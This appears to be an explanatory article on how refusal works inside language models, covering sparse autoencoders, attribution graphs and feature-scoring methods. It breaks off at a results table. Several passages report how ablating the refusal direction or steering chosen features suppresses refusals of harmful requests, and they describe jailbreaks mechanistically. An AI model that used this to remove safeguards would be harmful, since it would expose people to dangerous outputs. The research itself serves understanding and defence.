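# Refusal circuits in language models, traced with sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs

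## Refusal, features and sparse autoencoders

A refusal circuit is the part of a language model's internal computation that leads it to decline a request. Developers train chat assistants to decline harmful requests, such as for help building a weapon, and this training usually works. But a model may refuse a plain question and then answer the same question when it is disguised, and such failures can be hard to explain without looking inside the model. A prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse is called a jailbreak. Researchers have tried to explain both refusals and jailbreaks by splitting the model's activity into features, small components that a person can often interpret as a concept, and tracing how these features affect one another as the model produces its reply.

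### How training produces a refusal

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This base model has not been specifically trained to refuse anything. Developers then fine-tune it, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the highly graded replies more likely.

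The effect is easy to measure in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies from every stage of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve of these copies, partly on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The rate of unsafe answers was 39.0% for the base model, 3.9% for the finished chat version, and 7.6% for the finished "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Most of the drop had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the chat version's rate was 3.0%. Its rate rose after training on preferred and rejected replies, then fell only part of the way back after reinforcement learning. The copies differ in both training data and method, so these figures can't show which caused the changes.

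The standard for a good refusal has also changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent that the prompt implied. This approach was brittle. For example, o3 refused one request for technical details about setting off pyrotechnics but answered another that asked for the same details. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the reply itself, multiplying a safety grade by a helpfulness grade, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply therefore scores zero however useful it is, and a refusal scores higher if it gives a reason and offers an alternative.

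### The first word as a stand-in for the decision

A model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

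When Qi and colleagues made the Llama-2-7B base model start its answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, even though the model had had no safety training. They also compared the probabilities that chat models and their base versions assign to each token of a harmful answer. These probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

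Researchers who want to explain a refusal often explain only its first word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic whose refusals typically start with "I apologize", and treats the initial "I" as "a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse". *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same idea with "I" as the first word of a refusal and "Here" as the first word of a compliant answer. The difference between the probabilities of these two words is a single number, so researchers can calculate how much any internal component contributed to it.

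It remains a proxy, as Yeo and colleagues acknowledge, because a refusal runs over many tokens and no single token determines whether a response is a refusal. A sample GPT-5 refusal in Yuan and colleagues' paper opens with "Sorry", so the proxy also has to be chosen to suit the model being studied.

Reasoning models complicate this further, because they write a chain of thought before the reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open reasoning models produce several chains of thought for each prompt and several replies for each chain. Outcomes varied much less once the chain was fixed, so part of the decision is made during the written reasoning. A result in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) seems to point the other way. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the first token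 of the chain predicted the eventual refusal or compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while the word written at that position predicted almost nothing. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random refused case above a random answered one; guessing gives 0.5.)

The two findings are probably compatible. A classifier can do well over thousands of prompts with fairly clear outcomes even if the chain of thought decides the close cases, and Yamaguchi and colleagues focused on prompts where the outcome varied between chains. In any case, Lindsey, Yeo and their colleagues traced refusals in models answering without a chain of thought, where the decision has to be made by the first word of the reply.

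### Layers, the residual stream and superposition

Inside the model each token becomes a long list of numbers, a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "it" can take in something from the noun it refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, using a large collection of simple units, the neurons. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

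$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(z), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(z')$$

The residual stream is the running total at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The model's activations at a given layer and position are the values of the residual stream there.

Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as directions in its activation space. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, and concepts stored along them interfere with one another only a little. *Scaling Monosemanticity*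 (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presents as hypotheses both that models represent concepts as directions and that they use more of these directions than they have dimensions.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the picture is right, an activation is a sum of a few concept directions, and the task is to recover them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do this from millions of recorded activations. It writes each activation $x$ as

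$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this token, $b$ is a constant vector (the bias) and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the other terms don't reproduce. The SAE's encoder computes the strengths as $f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$, where $w_i$ and $c_i$ are learned. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength.

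Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small on average, with $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction (everything in the sum except the error):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature strength, which pushes the SAE to use few active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would bring the penalty close to zero without making the features any sparser.

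A made-up case in three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose that only two features are active on a token, one for weapons with direction $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and strength 2, and one for requests for instructions with direction $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and strength 5. Let the bias be $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The reconstruction is

$$2\,(1, 0, 0) + 5\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0.5, 0.5, 0) = (2.5,\ 3.5,\ 4.0)$$

If the true activation is $(2.8, 3.5, 3.6)$, the error is $(0.3, 0, -0.4)$, with squared length 0.25. Both directions have length 1, so at $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is 7 and the loss is 7.25. A third feature pointing exactly along the error could remove it, but it would need a strength of 0.5, which would add 0.5 to the penalty to save 0.25. The loss is therefore lower if the SAE leaves the error in place. The loss doesn't measure how the error affects the model's behaviour, and even a small error can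 have a large effect if a later layer is sensitive to it.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Training an SAE is expensive, so outside researchers often rely on published ones, which limits the models they can study. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined refusal in three chat models but confined their SAE analysis to Gemma and Llama because they found no public SAE for their version of Qwen.

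An SAE describes activations at one place in the model. A transcoder is a related network that approximates what an MLP layer computes. Attribution graphs use transcoder features to trace influence from layer to layer.

### Labels, steering and ablation

Training a sparse autoencoder gives each feature an index but no label. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what they have in common. The top passages for one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet almost all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so researchers labeled it after the bridge. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so Yeo and colleagues, for instance, use descriptions that a language model writes from the top passages.

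The passages that activate a feature most strongly can mislead because they show only the extreme end of what it does. Templeton and colleagues therefore checked a few features across their full activation range, using Claude 3 Opus to grade how well about 1,000 passages per feature matched the feature's label. Passages with strong activations matched well, but the match loosened at weaker activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. How reliably a feature fires when its concept is present was harder to measure. This matters for refusal because a researcher may want to infer from an inactive "weapons" feature that the model did not represent the weapon.

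Even an accurate label only describes when a feature is active, not whether the model uses it. Researchers test that by steering, which means changing the feature's strength while the model runs and observing how the output changes. For example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a harmless prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they turned down the features for Texas and turned up those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

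Ablation is steering that sets a feature to zero. Joad and colleagues encode the activation with an SAE, set the chosen features to zero, decode the rest and let the model continue from the result. As they define the procedure, the decoded activation replaces the original, which removes the error term along with the features. If the model then behaves differently, the missing features are the likely cause, but the missing error term may have contributed.

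### The refusal direction

Before anyone had traced refusals through features, there was a simpler result, and most of the feature work is in some way a reply to it. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal, in thirteen open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The computation takes no dictionary and no training. One records the activations on a set of harmful instructions and on a set of harmless ones, averages each set, and subtracts:

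$$r = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmless})$$

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes the finding that removing this direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, while adding it produced refusals of benign ones. This is stronger causal evidence than most interpretability results provide, and later studies have mainly qualified it. In the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, removing the direction still increased harmful compliance, but less reliably, and it typically reduced performance on ordinary reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%.

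Because the refusal direction is a difference of two averages, it combines everything that distinguishes the harmful set from the harmless one: the topics, the way people phrase such requests, and the refusal that is about to follow. Yeo and colleagues make roughly this complaint when they write that the direction gives limited insight into how refusal works. Intervening on the direction changes the output, but this doesn't show which concepts in a given prompt pushed the activation along it.

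There may also be more than one refusal direction. Joad and colleagues computed eleven from different sets of prompts, some that a model should decline on safety grounds and others that were too vague to answer or required abilities the model lacks. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, and a few pairs came close to 0. Yet adding any of the eleven had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for harmful and benign prompts alike. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, from citing a policy to asking for missing context. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30–50% of the vague or impossible requests. This suggests that a single direction can control refusal even though the underlying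 mechanism has several parts.

The refusal direction is hardest to interpret when it is inactive on a harmful prompt. In 2025 work that *Minionese* also summarizes, Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction's tokens and a different one for refusal at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction in place. Measuring the refusal direction alone therefore can't show whether a jailbroken model failed to represent the harm or represented it without refusing.

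## How an attribution graph is built and read

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active on a token. An attribution graph is meant to show what activated those features and what they affect, for one prompt and one output token. Most of its nodes are features, and its edges measure how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Lindsey and colleagues used in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

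### From autoencoders to transcoders

Suppose one SAE has a weapons feature at an early layer and another has a harmful-request feature at a later layer. To calculate how much the first feature contributes to the second, a researcher has to follow its effect through the MLPs in between. An MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of changing one part of its input depends on the rest of the input, and no single number describes the contribution.

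A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input. The prediction is a sum of a few features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The nonlinear step now happens inside the feature, when it switches on or off. Only attention, normalization and addition remain between one feature's decoder vector and the next feature's encoder vector, and these are much easier to handle.

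The transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues introduced in 2024 each cover a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer but contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

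JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of every layer so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The training loss combines reconstruction error and sparsity, as for an SAE, but sums them over all layers. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active on each token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

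Cross-layer features make graphs shorter. Models often repeat or amplify the same information over many layers, and per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each repetition. On one analogy prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. But the original model may actually use all seven steps, in which case the simpler graph misdescribes it.

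### The replacement model and its local version

Swapping every MLP for its reconstruction gives the replacement model, which is only a rough substitute for the original. With the largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token for about 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues had kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also compound, because an error at one layer changes the input to the next.

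To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model by making two changes to the general one. At each layer and token position, they add a constant equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's output. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on the others) and the normalization denominators (the numbers the model divides its activations by to rescale them) at the values the original model computed on the prompt.

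The local replacement model then produces exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt, but its constants are wrong for any other prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. An exact match doesn't prove that the two models reach the output in the same way, since the added constants would make the output match even if the features were useless.

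Freezing makes every step linear except the thresholds inside the features, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The drawback is that the graph shows what information attention moved between positions but not why.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (the vectors the model starts with), the active features, the errors, and the output tokens. An error node stands for the part of one MLP output that the transcoder did not reconstruct. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for it.

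The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's strength times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J^{\ell}\, e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector the source adds at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, and $J^{\ell}$ is a matrix describing how the frozen attention and normalization carry a signal from the source to the target. If the source and target are at the same token position and attention and normalization play no part, $J^{\ell}$ leaves the signal unchanged and the weight is a dot product, which is large when the source adds something the target responds to. For embeddings and errors, the embedding or error vector replaces the strength and decoder vectors.

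The target's input before its threshold, $h_t$, is then the sum of its incoming edges, as Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write it:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

In an invented example of a refusal, a user asks for something dangerous, which activates two harm features, one for weapons and one for explosives. These features and one error node feed into a harmful-request feature.

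| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge to the harmful-request feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Explosives feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Error node | – | – | 0.8 | 20% |

The edges into the harmful-request feature add up to 4.0. If the feature's threshold is 2.5, it switches on with a strength of 4.0. If its weight to the output "I" is 0.75, the edge from the feature to "I" is 3.0, so the feature adds 3.0 to the logit of "I", the raw score that the model converts into a probability. This multiplies the odds of "I" against all other tokens by about 20.

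The threshold matters when a researcher wants to predict the effect of removing a feature. Removing the weapons feature cuts the harmful-request feature's input from 4.0 to 2.0. This is below the threshold, so the harmful-request feature switches off completely, although a researcher going by the edge alone would expect it to lose only half its strength.

### Indirect influence and the graph scores

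The weapons feature in the example has no edge to "I", yet it clearly matters to the output. To measure such indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They put the results in a matrix $A$ and add up paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (\mathrm{Id} - A)^{-1} - \mathrm{Id}$$

$\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and each entry of $B$ sums the strengths of all paths between two nodes. In the example, the harmful-request feature is the only input to "I", so its influence on "I" is 1. The weapons feature has an influence of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the explosives feature 0.3, and the error node 0.2. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that strongly suppresses refusal would count as much as one that strongly promotes it.

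Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of end-to-end influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output through features. In the example, suppose that each of the two harm features gets all its input from the embedding of a different word in the request. The two embeddings then have influences of 0.5 and 0.3 on "I", and the error node has the remaining 0.2, so the replacement score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

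The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node with inputs, it takes the share of input that comes from features or embeddings instead of errors, and averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The output node itself gets a weight of 1. Only the harmful-request feature has an error among its inputs, so

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1}{1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.3} = \frac{2.6}{2.8} \approx 0.93$$

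The completeness and replacement scores diverge more in deeper graphs. Suppose a token feeds one feature, that feature feeds another, and the second feeds the output, and at each of these three steps 20% of the input comes from errors. Completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The gap also appears in real graphs. For one prompt about patent examiners, the graphs from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness (0.78 and 0.80) but very different replacement scores (0.37 and 0.61). Neither score shows whether the features work as they do in the original model, so a high score alone is not a reason to trust a graph of a refusal.

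### Pruning, labels and supernodes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. A similar step keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

Ameisen and colleagues chose these pruning thresholds by hand, and the choice affects both the graph's size and its completeness score. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, the default of 80% left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and 70% left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. The scores fall because pruned nodes count as errors. Pruning the explosives feature from the refusal example would lower the replacement score from 0.8 to 0.5 and completeness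 from 0.93 to 0.8.

Researchers then interpret the features that remain. Features in early layers usually respond to particular words, and many in late layers promote particular output tokens, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. To label them, researchers look at the passages that activate each feature most strongly, the tokens it promotes, and its neighbours in the graph.

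Several features often play the same role on a given prompt. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt, and all three fed the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues merged them by hand into a supernode. With features grouped this way, the graph could be read as three paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and then to "DAG".

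Researchers group features by judgment, based on which aspect of the features they think is relevant. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, but none could produce all the groups they needed. They also did not score the simplified diagrams, because these often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts of the computation. A published circuit diagram therefore shows only selected parts of a pruned graph, which is itself built from an approximation of the model.

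The graph also leaves out inactive features. This is a problem for studying jailbreaks, where the most important fact may be that a refusal feature did not activate. Researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters, or compare two similar prompts and look for features that are active on only one.

### Testing a graph by intervention

Because the graph describes the local replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test these by steering the original model. If a cross-layer feature's contribution at layer 2 already causes part of its contribution at layer 3, changing both while the model runs counts the effect twice. To avoid this, they calculate the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model compute the later layers normally, with attention patterns still frozen.

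Part of the result is then guaranteed. In the refusal example, turning down the weapons feature would almost automatically lower the harmful-request feature, because the edge between them already measures that linear effect. The test is informative about the effect further on, where "I" should become less likely.

Addition is a clear example because the right answer is known. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, its graph has one path for the final digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the separate paths suggest it should, and the final digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. The graph correctly showed which features affected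 which part of the answer, but it was less reliable for predicting the exact output.

They also ran a broader check on 20 prompts, ablating every feature in each graph and measuring the effect on downstream features. The rank correlation between this effect and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. In individual case studies, though, setting a feature to zero often doesn't change the model's output, so researchers have to set it to a negative multiple of its original strength. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their interventions only partly capture the real mechanism.

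### Weights that hold across prompts

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. To find out whether the weapons feature generally feeds the harmful-request feature, one can look at the part of the weight that doesn't depend on the prompt. This is the virtual weight, the dot product of the target's encoder vector with everything the source adds at the layers in between:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell},\ e_t \Big\rangle$$

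It covers only the direct route through the residual stream and leaves out anything that attention moves between positions.

Raw virtual weights are hard to interpret because of interference. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, every pair has some weight between them, and it can be large even if the features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by using how strongly the features fire together over a large body of text. The result is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens:

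$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Suppose a harmful-request feature has strengths of 4, 2, 0 and 0 on four tokens, and a weapons feature has strengths of 4, 1, 0 and 0. The product of the two strengths averages 4.5, and the harmful-request feature's strength averages 1.5, so a virtual weight of 0.5 gives a TWERA of 0.5 × 4.5 / 1.5 = 1.5. A cooking feature with strengths of 0, 0, 5 and 3 has a TWERA of zero, even if its virtual weight is larger, because it is never active on the same token as the harmful-request feature.

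This correction can shrink or remove inhibitory links, because two features are rarely active together if one reliably prevents the other from firing. Global weights are therefore better for finding what promotes a refusal than what suppresses one. Lindsey and colleagues used them to look for the kinds of harm that activate Claude's harmful-request features.

### Open tools

Outside researchers can't trace Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, but they can now apply the method to open models. The main tool is the free software library described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Given a prompt and a model with trained transcoders, the library computes the graph, prunes it, displays it for labeling and grouping, and lets the user steer features. By default, it traces up to ten of the most likely next tokens. It can also trace the difference between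 two tokens' logits, such as those of "I" and "Here".

Hanna and colleagues repeated Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, which is small enough to run on a free online GPU, and the model's answer again switched to "Sacramento". Users who don't program can make and steer graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. In 2026 Neuronpedia announced graphs that trace attention.

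The *circuit-tracer* library needs transcoders for every MLP in a model, so the choice of models is still narrow. Hanna and colleagues supported models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the library's PyPI page now also lists GPT-OSS 20B and versions of Gemma-3 up to 27B. For refusal, it matters whether the transcoders were trained on a chat model. The page's demonstration for the chat version of Gemma-2 2B uses transcoders trained on the base model, which had no refusal training for them to learn from. The Gemma-3 transcoders cover both the base and chat versions.

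Researchers can also train their own transcoders, though this takes substantial compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that spreads the work over several GPUs. They trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, and compressing the training data reduced its size from about 20 terabytes to 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, though on smaller models than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

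Reading one graph still takes an experienced person around two hours, according to *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). Birardi and Paulo's software tests each feature on a handful of related prompts and groups features that respond alike. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, it sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made version scored 0.70 and 0.30 on the same measures but used only 21 features, so the software's higher scores are partly due to its using more features.

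Steering the model with the groups is a better test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another. With the best setting for each pair, the answer switched to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 cases, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. The groups' success rate fell to 18.9% on questions about painters. All four sets of test questions involved facts that take two steps to recall, so it is unknown whether the procedure would sort the features behind a refusal.

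## Searching for the features that cause refusal

An attribution graph explains one word on one prompt and requires transcoders for every layer. Many studies of refusal use SAEs instead, which takes less work. Researchers rank the SAE features by some score, steer the highest-ranked ones, and check whether the model still refuses. The choice of score matters a lot because a feature can seem closely tied to refusal but have little effect on the reply.

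### Labels and causes

A label only describes when a feature is active, so it can be misleading about what the feature causes. A weapons feature might fire on every request about weapons but influence only the technical vocabulary of the answer. Conversely, one of the features that Yeo and colleagues found to affect refusal in Llama-3.1-8B had the automatic label "references to advertising and promotional content". They looked for causal effects first and used labels only to interpret what they had found.

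Statistics computed from activations can also pick out features that predict the output without affecting it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows this with a simple case. Suppose two quantities inside a model always rise and fall together on ordinary prompts, but the output depends only on the second. The first then predicts the output perfectly on those prompts, but changing it alone doesn't change the output. Refusal data probably contain many such pairs, because dangerous topics, certain phrasings and refusals tend to occur together.

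Steering often pushes activations in a direction in which they never varied across the recorded prompts. Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that without further assumptions about the model, those recordings can't determine the size of the effect of such a push, or even its sign.

Guo and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting the effect of ablating a single feature, using GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model. One used a linear probe, a regression of the output on the feature's activity. The other used the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the feature's contribution changes very slightly. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because it used only the feature's activity at the final token. It predicted no effect for features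 that never fired there, and the researchers counted this as a wrong sign.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results. Their tasks were factual recall, word puzzles and arithmetic, so the study is evidence about search methods but not direct evidence about how refusal works.

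### Three ways to score a feature

Yeo and colleagues tested three scores on refusal and a combination of two of them. To see how the scores differ, suppose the model refuses a request for instructions to build a bomb but answers a matching request about a cake.

The simplest score is the activation difference, which is a feature's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. This score doesn't take the model's output into account, so a feature for explosives will score highly whether or not the refusal depends on it.

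Another score is the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the refusal direction. Adding or removing the refusal direction changes refusal, so a feature that writes along it should have a similar effect when it is active. But the score does not depend on whether the feature is active on a given prompt. It can also miss features that work indirectly. For example, a weapons feature may trigger a refusal by activating a later feature, without writing along the refusal direction.

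The third score estimates a causal effect. In activation patching, researchers run the model on the harmful prompt, replace one internal value with the value from the harmless prompt, and let the model finish. They then measure how far the output has moved toward compliance, for example with

$$m = P(\text{“Here”}) - P(\text{“I”})$$

This is a real experiment on the model, but it takes a separate run for every feature, and a single layer's SAE can have tens of thousands. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a linear approximation. If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, the estimated effect is the slope of $m$ with respect to that strength, times the change in strength:

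$$\Delta m_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\left(f_i^{\text{harmless}} - f_i^{\text{harmful}}\right)$$

For instance, if a feature has a strength of 4 on the bomb request and 0 on the cake request, and the slope is −0.1, the estimated effect is −0.1 × (0 − 4) = 0.4 in favour of compliance. Two forward passes give the strengths on both prompts, and one backward pass gives the slopes for all features at once. The edges of an attribution graph are also linear, but they are computed in a stand-in model with frozen attention that is designed to make them linear. Attribution patching uses the original model, so its linear estimates are approximate.

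That error can be large when the model is very confident. Suppose the probability of "I" depends on a feature's strength $f$ through the S-shaped curve

$$P(\text{“I”}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(5f - 10)}}$$

The probability of refusal is almost 1 when the feature's strength is 4 and almost 0 when its strength is 0, so removing the feature eliminates the refusal. But the curve is nearly flat at 4, so the slope there predicts a drop of only 0.0009. Yeo and colleagues reduce this underestimate by averaging the slope over ten points between the two activations, a technique called integrated gradients. In this example, the average predicts a drop of 1.00.

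Averaging doesn't help with the choice of output. The contrast between "I" and "Here" reflects everything that makes one opening word more likely than the other, and much of that is unrelated to harm. A feature that promotes lists or code may favour "Here" over "I" on any prompt. When Yeo and colleagues applied attribution patching to all of Gemma's features, the top ones often concerned "creativity" or "programming syntax". The method works better for tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject, where one word contains the whole behaviour.

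### Twenty features per prompt

In their combined method, Yeo and colleagues first kept the 10 features in each layer whose decoder directions were closest to the refusal direction. They then ranked these candidates by attribution patching and used the 20 with the highest scores as the set for each prompt. Filtering layer by layer, instead of taking the closest features overall, allows the set to include features in earlier layers that affect refusal through later ones.

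They tested the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with public SAEs that others had trained on the base versions. For each method, they turned down the chosen features on 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks of harmful requests (JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench) and measured how often the model complied. They treated removing the whole refusal direction as an upper bound, though it has an advantage over any of the feature sets because it acts at every layer.

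A reply can contain no refusal phrase and still not comply with the request. Strong steering, for example, sometimes made Llama repeat "the" or give irrelevant business advice. Llama Guard, a common safety classifier, often labeled nonsense as unsafe, so using it would have counted some nonsense as successful jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues instead used the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether a reply does what the harmful request asked.

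The combined method reduced refusals effectively in both models. Choosing features by their closeness to the refusal direction worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, probably because the closest features clustered around the layer where the direction was measured. Attribution patching alone did poorly. Choosing features by activation difference was unstable and often picked irrelevant ones, especially in Gemma, where steering them badly damaged the model's arithmetic. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and prediction loss (lower is better) on replies to ordinary instructions.

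| What was steered | Gemma: GSM8K | Gemma: loss | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2% | 0.291 | 83.7% | 0.145 |
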